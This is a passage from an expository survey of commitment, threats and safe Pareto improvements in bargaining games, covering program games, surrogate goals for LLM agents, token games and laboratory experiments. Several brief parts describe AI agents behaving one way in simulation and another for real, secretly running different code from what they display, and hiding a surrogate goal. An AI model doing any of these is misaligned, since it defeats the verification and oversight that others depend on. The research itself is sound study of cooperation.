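In the drivers' game, Column can hold Row's payoff to 1 by daring, since Row then does best to swerve. Column cannot push it any lower, and the same is true with the roles reversed. The theorem therefore implies that conditional commitments can support every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each driver at least 1. These pairs fill a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5), and (3, 3) is the midpoint of the side joining (5, 1) and (1, 5).

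Conditional commitments make (3, 3) an equilibrium, which it was not without them. Both drivers can submit a program that swerves if the two programs have the same text and dares if they don't. A driver who submits anything else faces an opponent who dares, and so gets at most 1 instead of 3.

The same method supports (5, 1). Both drivers submit a program under which Row dares and Column swerves if the texts match, and both dare if they don't. Column gets 1 and couldn't get more by submitting a different program. A mirror-image program supports (1, 5). The method can even support (1, 1), with a joint plan in which both drivers swerve five times out of six and crash the other time.

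Row still prefers (5, 1) and Column still prefers (1, 5). If Row submits the program for (3, 3) and Column submits the one for (1, 5), the texts differ, so both programs dare and the drivers crash. Daring is the punishment each program uses to protect its agreement, and both programs carry it out here because the drivers chose different agreements.

A milder punishment would reduce this danger. To protect (3, 3), a program needs to dare only slightly more than one time in seven when the texts differ, because a driver who dares against it then expects just under 3. If two drivers submit different versions of this program, they crash only about once in 49 plays and expect about 2.76 each. But if Column insists on (1, 5) and always dares otherwise, Row's milder program still averages about −0.43, which is less than the 1 Row would get by giving way.

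Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the players have to coordinate. They compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale takes place only if both sign the same one. They expect that talking beforehand will usually solve the problem. Talking can help two people find the same contract, but it may not settle which of them gets the better terms.

The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests that each side commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split that leaves both better off than the mixed equilibrium. In the drivers' game, the mixed equilibrium gives each driver about 2.67, so each must get between about 2.67 and 3.33 of the 6 units. Both sides could use the same bargaining solution to pick a split from this range. The Foundation points out that the proposal fails if they use different solutions or estimate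 the payoffs differently.

Programs can also fail to agree because the principals who submit them misjudge each other. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, imagine two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. The first principal gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second gets the reverse. Each gets 1 from slot 3, and nothing if the assistants name different slots. Suppose each principal thinks the other will probably submit a flexible program, which asks for its own principal's favourite slot but yields to a program that always names the other slot. Each then does best to submit a stubborn program, which names its own principal's favourite whatever it reads in the other program. Both do so, and the meeting never takes place. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate after such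 a failure, a form of safe Pareto improvement.

### Disclosing a secret on conditions

The folk theorem assumes that both sides know the payoffs. Forges extended it to players with private information in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). In this setting, conditional commitments can support only incentive-compatible payoffs, under which no type of player would gain by posing as another.

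This restriction rules out some useful agreements. In the dispute over a territory, a tough B expected 0.45 from fighting, a weak B expected 0.2, and A, which could not tell them apart, expected 0.6. If they agreed instead to give a tough B 0.5 and a weak B 0.25, A would expect 0.625 and both types of B would gain too. But a weak B would claim to be tough so that it got 0.5 instead of 0.25.

B might be able to prove that it is tough, for instance by admitting inspectors. When proof is possible, agents often reveal the truth because silence would make the other side suspect the worst. Economists call this unravelling. Here, though, a tough B would still get only 0.45 if A believed it was tough.

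Proof can also be dangerous if it reveals a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country, B, with a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors assessing B's army would discover which one. The other country would launch a surprise attack only if it knew the right place. If such an attack would reduce B's payoff by 0.1, a tough B that admitted inspectors would get 0.35 instead of 0.45, so it keeps them out and the two sides fight.

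DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional as well. B commits to revealing its type only if A has committed to the agreed division and to making no surprise attack. A commits to these terms only if B has made the matching commitment. If B submits anything else, A demands the whole territory and B has to fight, which leaves B with 0.45 or 0.2. If A submits anything else, B reveals nothing and fights, which leaves A with 0.4. Both sides therefore do better by agreeing, and a weak B cannot pose as a tough one. They also prove that commitments of this kind can support any feasible payoffs that give each type at least what it could secure if the others punished it while keeping their own information secret.

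The result requires disclosures and commitments to be verifiable. In the model, a player can stay silent but cannot disclose anything false. Inspectors might be able to check the size of an army, but a government's willingness to bear losses is harder to check. B must also be able to confirm, before it reveals anything, that A's commitment rules out an attack. Otherwise, B has the same reason to refuse as before.

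Reading the other side's code may reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information separate from the code for the agent's strategy. Alternatively, both agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what their commitments allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside.

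They also construct a program that does not depend on exact matching. Like Oesterheld's, it sometimes cooperates without checking, so an opponent can exploit it a little. If it cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, an opponent can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by submitting a different program.

### When only one side can look

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a simpler case, in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting a company's AI assistant manage it. If the company is honest, each gains $25,000. If it cheats, it gains $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. She expects the company to cheat, so she does not hire it.

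Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a test environment and see what it would do. Staying away is still an equilibrium, but there is another in which the company cheats 7% of the time, while Alice runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the company blindly. She then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. She doesn't always run the test because the company would then always be honest, and she would be wasting her money. A cheaper test would make the company cheat less, but Alice wouldn't use it more often. At a price of $1,000, the company would cheat only 1% of the time.

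In other games, the ability to simulate harms the player who has it. In Chicken, if Row can simulate Column for free and always responds in its own interest, Column can dare and Row will yield, as if Column had moved first.

Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation can leave both players worse off when cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy. Suppose a company could open an account that would earn the company and Alice 1 unit each, protected by a code it picks at random. Anybody with the code could rob the company. If Alice did, she would gain 2 units and the company would lose 10. Alice cannot guess the code, so the company opens the account. If she could learn the code by simulating the company's software for free, the company would not open the account, and both would get nothing.

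These results do not involve threats. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes its best response to what it learns, so it never carries out a threat that would leave it worse off. They think this assumption limits how widely their results apply. A simulator that could commit itself might use what it learned to work out which threats would succeed, but they do not test this in their model.

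Transparency between two sides can make dangerous commitments harder or easier. Clifton (2020) notes in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that a country under close observation would find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret. But a driver in a game of Chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it happen.

### Whether AI systems could commit more credibly than people

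People can seldom show each other what will govern their decisions, but an AI developer could publish an agent's code or let the other side audit its instructions. The Center on Long-Term Risk has suggested using subagents that must follow auditable instructions, so that the other side would have to inspect only the subagent.

Special hardware could help prove that the published program is the one in use. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes processors that run a program in a protected area, where even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change it. The processor can also issue cryptographic proof of which program is running. The paper argues that this would let an AI agent commit to forgetting something, which a person cannot do. An AI inspector that reported on B's army and provably forgot the location of the army's weak point would remove B's main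 reason for keeping inspectors out.

But proving which program is running does not show what it will do. Most current AI agents rely on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of parameters. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, observe that other agents cannot interpret these parameters, and propose having language models write each agent's strategy as readable code. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it.

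Exact matching does not require any such understanding, since two copies of the same network with the same instructions could recognise each other however opaque they were. But agents that bargain for different principals will usually have different instructions. Simulation does not require understanding either, but it works only if the network cannot distinguish a simulated negotiation from the real one. Otherwise it may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real one.

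The program that the other side inspects must be the one that controls what the agent does. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but neither can be sure that this code controls the other's finger. Developers can also change software after an inspection. Researchers have found ways to extract information from protected hardware, for example by measuring how long its operations take.

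Imperfect verification can deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who displays the matching program but secretly runs an aggressive one gets 50 if the switch goes unnoticed and 20 if the other side detects it in time. The switch is not worthwhile if the chance of detection is above two thirds. When the gain from cheating is larger, detection has to be more reliable.

Verification can't prevent incompatible commitments if it finishes after they are made. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AI systems each irrevocably commit to demanding 60% of a resource before verification is complete. Conditional commitments would prevent this clash only if both systems made them before any unconditional ones and could wait for verification to finish before acting.

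## Agreements that limit the damage of failed bargaining

Conditional commitments let Row and Column enforce almost any agreement about the road, but the drivers still have to choose one. A safe Pareto improvement changes how they choose, without making the choice for them, so that both do better than they would have in the original game, whatever its outcome would have been.

Suppose each driver expects to dare while the other swerves, for a payoff of 5. Neither will then agree that both should swerve, for 3 each, or to toss a coin to decide who swerves. Asking the drivers what they expect doesn't help, because a driver who expects to lose can get better terms by claiming otherwise. But both would accept a change that made a crash less harmful, provided it gave neither a new reason to dare.

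The Center on Long-Term Risk sees a precedent for such agreements in single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies. Fighting still determines the winner, but far fewer people die.

### Surrogate goals

Suppose an AI agent runs Bob's business. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she has wasted $100 and Bob has lost customers. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) uses this example to explain surrogate goals, and describes an attempt to build them into language models. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. The agent responds exactly as it would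 have to the original threat, but if it refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the market is worth $200 to either of them, the advertisements would cost Bob $500, and the agent gives in three times out of four. Alice always carries out her threat if the agent refuses.

| | Bob's expected loss | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens to advertise** | $275 | $125 |
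| **Alice threatens to burn money** | $150 | $125 |

The surrogate goal only removes the harm Bob suffers when a threat fails. He still loses the market three times out of four, so the goal doesn't protect him from extortion.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name a year later. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of a person who receives death threats and makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. People can't easily change their goals like this, but the designer of an AI system might be able to.

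A surrogate goal should not affect what the agent does when nobody is threatening it, which is why the goal involves a kind of sphere that doesn't occur naturally. An agent that simply hated the burning of money might spend its time trying to stop strangers from doing it. Alternatively, the agent could care about the surrogate only when somebody uses it as a threat, but it would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers to trade.

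The agent also has to give in to the new threat exactly as often as to the old one. If it gave in more often, extortion would become more profitable. If it gave in less often, Alice would go back to the advertisements. Baumann adds that threateners might punish people for adopting defences that make threats less profitable, by harming something the target really cares about. A neutral surrogate goal gives them no such reason, whereas a policy of never giving in to threats leaves Alice worse off.

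Alice must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. Once the agent has the goal, it has a reason to hide it, because nobody will threaten to burn money if they think the agent doesn't care about that. Bob would therefore do better to announce the goal before the agent adopts it, or to build it in openly from the start.

### Games with the same structure

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, gave the idea a formal basis. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or let the other have it, and each can raise an army or not. A country without an army is open to invasion, so raising one is better whatever the other side does. With armies on both sides, the payoffs are:

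| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. The governments don't know what the representatives will do, and war is possible.

The countries can improve on this by giving their representatives new instructions, each binding only if the other country gives the same ones. The representatives may not raise armies. If both demand the desert, there is no war and each country actually gets 1, but the representatives must treat this outcome as if it were worth −3. They therefore face the same numbers as before, so if they would both have demanded the desert and caused a war, they now both demand it without a war. The other outcomes are worth the same as before.

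The argument rests on two assumptions about the representatives:

- They never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does. Removing such an action doesn't change how they choose among the rest.
- They play isomorphic games in the same way, once they have removed all the dominated actions.

Two games are isomorphic if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs can turn one into the other. Rescaling replaces each payoff *v* with *mv* + *b*, where *m* is positive, much like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A player who compares expected payoffs makes the same choices after rescaling.

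### Commitments that others can check afterwards

To verify the new instructions, each country must be able to see what the other's representative is trying to achieve. That may be possible with some computer programs, but hardly with a cabinet of ministers. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies commitments that an observer can check afterwards from the players' actions. A court could enforce such a commitment, or a player that broke it could lose its reputation.

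The simplest such agreement is a promise not to use certain actions, as in disarmament. Players can also agree on a rule that replaces any wasteful outcome with a better one, once they have convincingly revealed what they would have done.

The third method, a token game, doesn't require anybody to reveal their intentions. Each player writes an action on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over at the same time. The written actions have no effect in themselves, but the players have committed in advance to what they will do for each combination. They keep their own goals and make their own choices.

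In one example, two countries dispute part of a seaway. If one sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. Controlling the whole seaway, including the other country's established part, is worth more than controlling the disputed part alone. It would give one country 8 and the other −1, though neither country would bring this outcome about by itself. Suppose a lottery gives the whole seaway to the winner of the token game with probability 2/3, and to the loser otherwise. The winner's expected payoff is still 5, while the loser's rises from 0 to 2.

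### A token game for Chicken

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies the method to the drivers' game with one extra action, which lets Column concede. Conceding gives Row 8 and Column 0 whatever Row does. Column never wants to concede, because swerving gets it 1 if Row dares and 3 if Row swerves. But conceding gives the two drivers a total of 8 units, and no other outcome gives them more than 6.

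Suppose the drivers can also pay each other. They agree to play this token game:

| | Column writes "dare" | Column writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Row writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Row writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

They produce the four results as follows:

- If only Row writes "dare", Column concedes and Row pays it 3. Row gets 8 − 3 = 5 and Column gets 3.
- If only Column writes "dare", Column concedes and Row pays it 5. Row gets 3 and Column gets 5.
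- If both write "swerve", Column concedes and Row pays it 4, so each gets 4.
- If both write "dare", a public lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise. Each expects −9 × 5/12 + 3 × 7/12 = −2.

Every payoff *v* in the original game has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. A lone winner still gets 5, and every other payoff has risen.

In the original game, a driver gains 2 by daring against another who swerves and loses 10 by daring against another who dares. In the token game, the driver gains 1 or loses 5. The loss is still five times the gain, so a driver should dare in the token game exactly when it would have dared on the road. In the mixed equilibrium, for instance, each driver still dares one time in six but expects 3.83 instead of 2.67. If both dare, each gets −2 instead of −9.

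The agreement keeps some risk of a crash because, without it, writing "dare" would be much less risky than daring on the road. If the drivers agreed to swerve whenever both wrote "dare", each would get 3 in that case. The best crash payoff they can reach while treating both sides alike is −2. A milder crash would require them either to find more than 8 units in total or to give a lone winner less than 5.

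### Burning, paying and betting

Token games can't help if the players have no room to improve the outcomes they might reach. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, three of the four outcomes are already on the Pareto frontier, so their payoffs can't change. Row's payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 are therefore fixed, and any rescaling that preserves all three also preserves −9. Payments don't help either, because each of the three outcomes already produces the highest total payoff, 6.

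Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied three ways to widen the possibilities.

**Burning utility.** A player can commit to destroying some of its own payoff. Suppose the drivers in the game with the extra action can do this but can't pay each other. The outcome (1, 5) is on the Pareto frontier, so it must stay fixed. Row's payoff of 1 lies between its other payoffs, so any rescaling that kept it fixed but changed the rest would make some outcome worse for Row. Only Column can gain, and its crash payoff can rise from −9 to −5. But no mixture of outcomes gives Column −5 while keeping Row at −9. The drivers therefore avoid the crash and burn enough utility to leave Row with −9 and Column with −5.

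In two-player games, burning makes an improvement possible in two cases. In the first, none of the outcomes that remain after removing dominated actions is on the Pareto frontier of the full game. In the second, exactly one of the remaining payoff pairs is on that frontier, and it includes the highest payoff of a player who could also get less. If an ordinary token game can't help, burning can benefit only one player.

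**Payments between the players.** Payments always allow an improvement if every outcome the players might reach has a total payoff below the highest available, as in the game with the extra action. If some of these outcomes reach the highest total, an improvement is still possible when one player gets the same payoff in every outcome that does, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest, and the player could also get a different payoff. For example, if Row gets 6 instead of 5 for daring alone in ordinary Chicken, the payoffs (6, 1) give the highest total. A token game can then raise Row's crash payoff from −9 to −6 and its payoff for swerving alone from 1 to 2, but Column gains nothing.

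**Bets with outsiders** can raise both drivers' expected payoffs even in ordinary Chicken. The drivers commit never to crash and sell an investor a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. If both write "dare", they swerve and each pays the investor 12, so each ends up with 3 − 12 = −9, as in a real crash. In the other cases, they make payments to each other that reproduce the original payoffs. They split the price of the contract equally, whatever happens. If the investor expects them to play the mixed equilibrium, in which both write "dare" one time in 36, the contract is worth 24/36, or 2/3. Each driver receives 1/3, which raises its expected payoff from 2.67 to 3.

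The drivers must not commit to their actions before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a crash more likely. The investor must have no way to influence the drivers, and the drivers must not learn the price until they have played. Under these conditions, such a contract works for almost any game in which some outcomes produce a higher total payoff than others. It needs an investor who thinks a bad outcome is possible, but the players don't have to estimate the odds. If nobody is willing to estimate the odds, two groups playing separate games can swap their contracts.

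The proposals that use payments or bets assume that each player can transfer any amount of utility without loss. A driver would need to be able to pay a sum that hurt as much as a crash, which is plausible if the crash only dents a car but not if it kills someone.

### How often an improvement exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions and checked how often each method could improve on them:

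| Method | At least one side can gain | Both sides can gain |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions for representatives | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Payments make by far the largest difference, but in most of the games where they help, only one player can gain. The other player would lose nothing by joining but would have no reason to make any effort. The percentages are also a poor guide to real disputes, whose payoffs are not random numbers. A dispute with a destructive outcome that both sides dread may offer more room for improvement than a typical random game, or less, as in ordinary Chicken.

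### Renegotiating after a failure

The proposals so far are meant for players who can't or won't estimate how the original game would go. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider players who do have beliefs about each other, which may be wrong, and who submit programs that can read one another. Each player adds a renegotiation step to whatever program it would have submitted anyway. The new program works like this:

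- If the other program doesn't renegotiate, follow the original program.
- If it does, work out what the two original programs would do to each other.
- If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, carry out the improvement. Otherwise, accept the original result.

The two AI assistants that insisted on different meeting times could then settle on slot 3, which gives each principal a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes an example with higher stakes. One AI system demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. If they fail to agree, renegotiation could let them fight for control without setting off the device.

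A generous fallback would encourage stubbornness. Suppose Row's program offers that both drivers swerve whenever they would otherwise crash. Column then gets 3 by daring against a daring Row, but only 1 by swerving, so it should always dare. If the fallback gives Column no more than 1, Column can't do better by daring against a daring Row than by swerving. The earlier plan, with its one-in-six chance of a crash, gives each driver exactly 1.

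DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no player expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate at least this far. Each player is then guaranteed at least its lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier. This payoff is 1 in the drivers' game and zero in a dispute over $100 that either side might win outright. In that dispute, a player could still get nothing, but a costly conflict could not leave it with less than nothing. They also show that no higher guarantee is possible in general.

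The main assumption is that players won't punish each other for being willing to renegotiate. If two programs can't agree on an improvement, each must treat the other as it would have treated the other's original program. The Center on Long-Term Risk has found that one of the published programs offers its fallback too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by demanding more. It thinks a more conditional offer would solve the problem but has not confirmed this.

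### Will players treat the new game like the old one?

A token game is safe only if the players write down what they would otherwise have done. Two drivers who would both have swerved on the road might both write "dare" because writing it is less frightening than driving at an oncoming car. Each would then get −2 instead of 3.

Schelling's focal points depend on features that don't appear in the payoffs, which is a reason to doubt Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumption. They reply that any context that matters should be part of the game's description. The assumption would then apply only if the new game reproduced that context. The theorem still holds under this reading, but it is less widely useful because most real disputes have a history.

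They also show that their two assumptions are consistent, using the example of representatives who share a book with one page for each kind of game and always follow its advice. Such players would treat isomorphic games alike, but the example doesn't show that people or AI systems resemble them. The assumption about dominated actions may also fail if representatives can make further commitments or meet repeatedly, because an action that is useless in a single game can be valuable as a threat.

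### Will cheaper conflict invite more threats?

People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and a country that no longer fears war might make larger demands. The designs above are meant to prevent this. An agent with a surrogate goal dislikes money being burned as much as it dislikes hostile advertisements, and the threatener has as much to lose as before. In the token game, the possible loss shrinks by the same proportion as the possible gain.

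But the people who set the agent's demands may not share its goals. If Bob knows that a failed threat will no longer hurt him, he could instruct the agent in advance to concede less, which would give Alice a reason to reject the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two ways to rule this out. A player could make the same demand whether or not the other side joins the arrangement, or it could make the demand it would have made if it had known from the beginning that the other side would not join.

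The difference matters if a player demands 60% from everybody because it expects most others to join, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that this opponent would not join. The player meets the condition of treating everybody alike, but the arrangement has still made it more aggressive. The Center has not settled which condition is necessary. A practical precaution is to give an agent its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining decisions, so that whoever sets the demands has something to lose.

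### Will threateners use the surrogate?

If the agent treats both threats exactly the same, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money to running advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less willing to give in to the threat of advertisements. But if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal, the agent would refuse more often and Bob would suffer more advertisements than before.

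The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests offering the threatener a small discount instead. The agent could treat Alice burning $95 as seriously as her spending $100 on advertising. She would save $5 whenever she carried out a threat, which might also compensate her for the risk that the agent was only pretending to care about burned money. If she ignored the offer, Bob would be no worse off than without a surrogate goal.

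The right discount is hard to choose because the same threat can cost different threateners different amounts. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines the case where only the threatener knows this cost, which can include lost reputation. Suppose the advertisements would bring one competitor $20 of new business, so their real cost is $80, while a second competitor would lose $20 of goodwill, so their real cost is $120. To attract the first competitor to the surrogate, the agent has to take seriously a threat to burn slightly less than $80. But the second competitor can then make an equally effective threat for about $40 less than before, and may start making threats that used to be too expensive. A surrogate that attracts every threatener therefore makes extortion cheaper for some of them. Baumann suggests a surrogate whose cost to the threatener varies with circumstances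 in much the same way as the cost of the original threat, but one may be hard to find.

A surrogate goal also can't deflect someone who would run the advertisements anyway. In Schelling's terms, that person is warning rather than threatening.

### Will everybody join?

A government known for its willingness to risk war may not want war to become less terrible. The token game partly addresses this worry, because a lone winner still gets 5 and the other side has the same reasons to give way. A player that refuses to join returns to a game that offers it no better outcome.

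But a player may still refuse a safe Pareto improvement to get a better version. In the game with the extra action, Row could propose a token game that adds 2 to its own payoff in every case and nothing to Column's. This is also a safe Pareto improvement, and Column could propose the reverse. If each insists on its own version, they return to the original game and may crash. In the random games, payments made these disagreements harder to settle, because they let one side take more of the gain at the other's expense. The guarantee that DiGiovanni and colleagues proved partly solves this problem, because the players can secure it without agreeing on a single improvement.

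A player might also reject every version because it has a better plan of its own. Oesterheld has pointed out that an arrangement can be better for everybody than default play without being better than every alternative. Row may prefer to throw out its steering wheel if it can do so before Column does. Renegotiation programs partly address this problem because a player can add them to any strategy, including a stubborn one.

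A player can use safe Pareto improvements only if it is still free to add them. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use them in most cases, but worries that hasty decisions could make this impossible. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. The system then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency if it had no way to reach a human.

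## Laboratory experiments with people

The results so far follow from assumptions about what players want and believe. In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs, decide who can threaten, promise or send messages, and observe what people do.

### Two trucks on a one-lane road

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published the best-known experiment on threats. Pairs of women who worked for a telephone company in New Jersey played the owners of two trucking companies, Acme and Bolt, whose trucks travelled in opposite directions. An owner earned 60 cents in imaginary money for each trip, minus 1 cent for every second it took. The short route had a stretch wide enough for only one truck, so if both entered it, one had to back out. Each owner also had a longer route to herself, but it was so slow that she lost money by using it.

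The owners did best by taking turns to go first. As in Chicken, each preferred the other to give way, and both lost if neither did. In some pairs, one or both owners controlled a gate on the one-lane stretch. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes how Acme's owner could close her gate to force Bolt's truck to back up, then reopen it and drive through.

In each condition, sixteen pairs played for 20 trips. Pairs gained an average of $2.03 without gates, lost $4.06 when only Acme had a gate, and lost $8.75 when both players had one.

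Even a player with the only gate did worse than when neither player had one. Acme gained $1.22 on average without gates and lost $1.19 when it alone had a gate. Bolt lost $2.87 when only Acme had a gate and $4.69 when both did, so having a gate did not protect Bolt. In *The Face of Bargaining* (1961), Deutsch related these results partly to the players' need to save face. Someone who gives way to a threat may feel humiliated, and the payoffs don't include this reason to resist.

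The gates were not commitments in Schelling's sense, because an owner could reopen hers at any time. The experiment therefore shows what happened when people could harm each other but could not bind themselves. An owner who couldn't speak to the other player could threaten to close her gate only by closing it, which delayed them both. Pairs with gates might have lost money for this reason alone, even if the gates had not made anybody more hostile.

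The imaginary money is another weakness, since a player with nothing to lose may enjoy beating the other. In 1966 the psychologist Philip Gallo had some pairs play a version of the game for real money and others for imaginary money. The pairs playing for real money cooperated more and earned far more. This suggests that the losses in Deutsch and Krauss's experiment are a poor guide to how much people would sacrifice in a real dispute, though it doesn't show that gates are harmless.

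In some later experiments, bargainers who could threaten each other earned less, while in others they used threats to signal their intentions, which helped them coordinate, and they earned more. In 1972 the psychologists Tedeschi, Bonoma and Schlenker proposed that a person decides whether to comply by multiplying the size of the promised reward or threatened punishment by the chance of receiving it. When they reviewed the experiments, they found that both the size and the chance affected compliance, as the theory of credibility implies. But their formula often failed to predict which conditions would produce more compliance.

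### Talking to the other driver

Deutsch and Krauss repeated their experiment in 1962 with headsets that let the owners talk. According to PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), the headsets made no significant difference to what the owners earned, and pairs who talked more did not earn more. Deutsch also reported a version in which the owners had to talk, and only the pairs with a single gate did better.

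The owners had plenty to gain from talking, because both would have profited from an agreement to alternate. They may have lacked practice in making such proposals. In 1966, Krauss and Deutsch coached players to suggest terms fair to both sides, and these players did better than those who talked without coaching.

### Why two voices can be worse than one

The trucking game lasted for 20 trips, so grudges could build up. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, studied people who played a game only once with each partner. "Battle of the sexes" is the standard name for games like the mixed-motive one between Holmes and Moriarty. If the players chose matching actions, one got 600 points and the other 200; otherwise, both got nothing. Points raised a player's chance of winning a small cash prize.

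Before choosing, the players could send no messages, one player could say what he planned to do, or both could do so at the same moment, in either one round or three. With payoffs of 600 and 200, the equilibria worked out earlier for Holmes and Moriarty give a prediction for each condition:

| Who can send a message | Pairs predicted to coordinate | Pairs that coordinated (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
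| Nobody | 37.5% | 48% |
| One player | 100% | 95% |
| Both, one round | 49% | 55% |
| Both, three rounds | 50% | 63% |

When only one player can send a message, he can name the outcome he prefers, and the other goes along with it because he would rather have 200 points than nothing. The economist Gary Charness points out that the outcome then depends on which player gets to send the message. When both can send messages, they often name different outcomes and are no closer to agreeing.

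Two-way messages still helped a little, and more rounds of messages helped more. After three rounds, the players coordinated more often than the theory allows, so some of them were probably more willing to give way than players who cared only about points. But they still coordinated far less often than pairs with a single speaker. The experimenters chose that speaker, which settled the conflict before the game began. In a real dispute, both sides would want to be the speaker, and each could refuse to listen.

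Letting both players send messages, rather than just one, is useful when they want the same outcome but are afraid to aim for it. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, in *Communication in Coordination Games*, studied a game in which one equilibrium was better for both players but riskier for anyone whose partner did something else. The players always reached the better equilibrium when both sent messages, but not always when only one did. Each player needs reassurance about what the other will do, and a message from one player reassures only the one who receives it.

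People can also try to signal without words, by giving something up. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues let one player choose between playing the game and taking a guaranteed payoff. If that payoff is 300 points, a player who turns it down must be hoping for 600, since the other successful outcome would give him only 200. His partner should work this out and let him have the 600.

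The option changed how people played, but the experimenters found only limited support for this explanation. Part of the effect seemed to arise because only one player had the option. That made him stand out, so both players could treat his favourite outcome as the focal point, which is consistent with Schelling's work on coordination.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

In the battle of the sexes, a player who says where he plans to go usually wants to go there. A promise is harder to believe when its maker would gain by breaking it. Early experiments with such promises, like those with threats, had inconsistent results. Promises sometimes led to trust and higher earnings, but people also sometimes used them to deceive each other.

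Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, designed a game in which a promise should have no effect on selfish players. If player A stays out, both players get $5. If A goes in, player B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die, in which case B gets $10 and A gets $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. A's average payoff when B rolls is therefore $10. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B kept the $14 or rolled and the die came up badly.

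A selfish B would not roll, so A should stay out. In some sessions B could first send A a handwritten note, and in others A could send one to B. Another version paid both players $7 if A stayed out, which made trusting B less attractive. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, 230 pairs played once each, and participants earned $16 on average in about an hour.

| Payoff if A stays out | Who can write | A goes in | B rolls | Both cooperate |
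|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | A | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Notes from B more than doubled the rate of cooperation in both versions, while notes from A made no significant difference. This fits the idea that promises mattered, since only B could make a promise that B would later be tempted to break.

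About half of the Bs who could write made a promise. Of these, 79% rolled, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of promising, because some Bs who promised to roll would have rolled anyway. The comparison between sessions avoids that problem. It shows that the chance to write raised the share of Bs who rolled by 22 to 24 percentage points.

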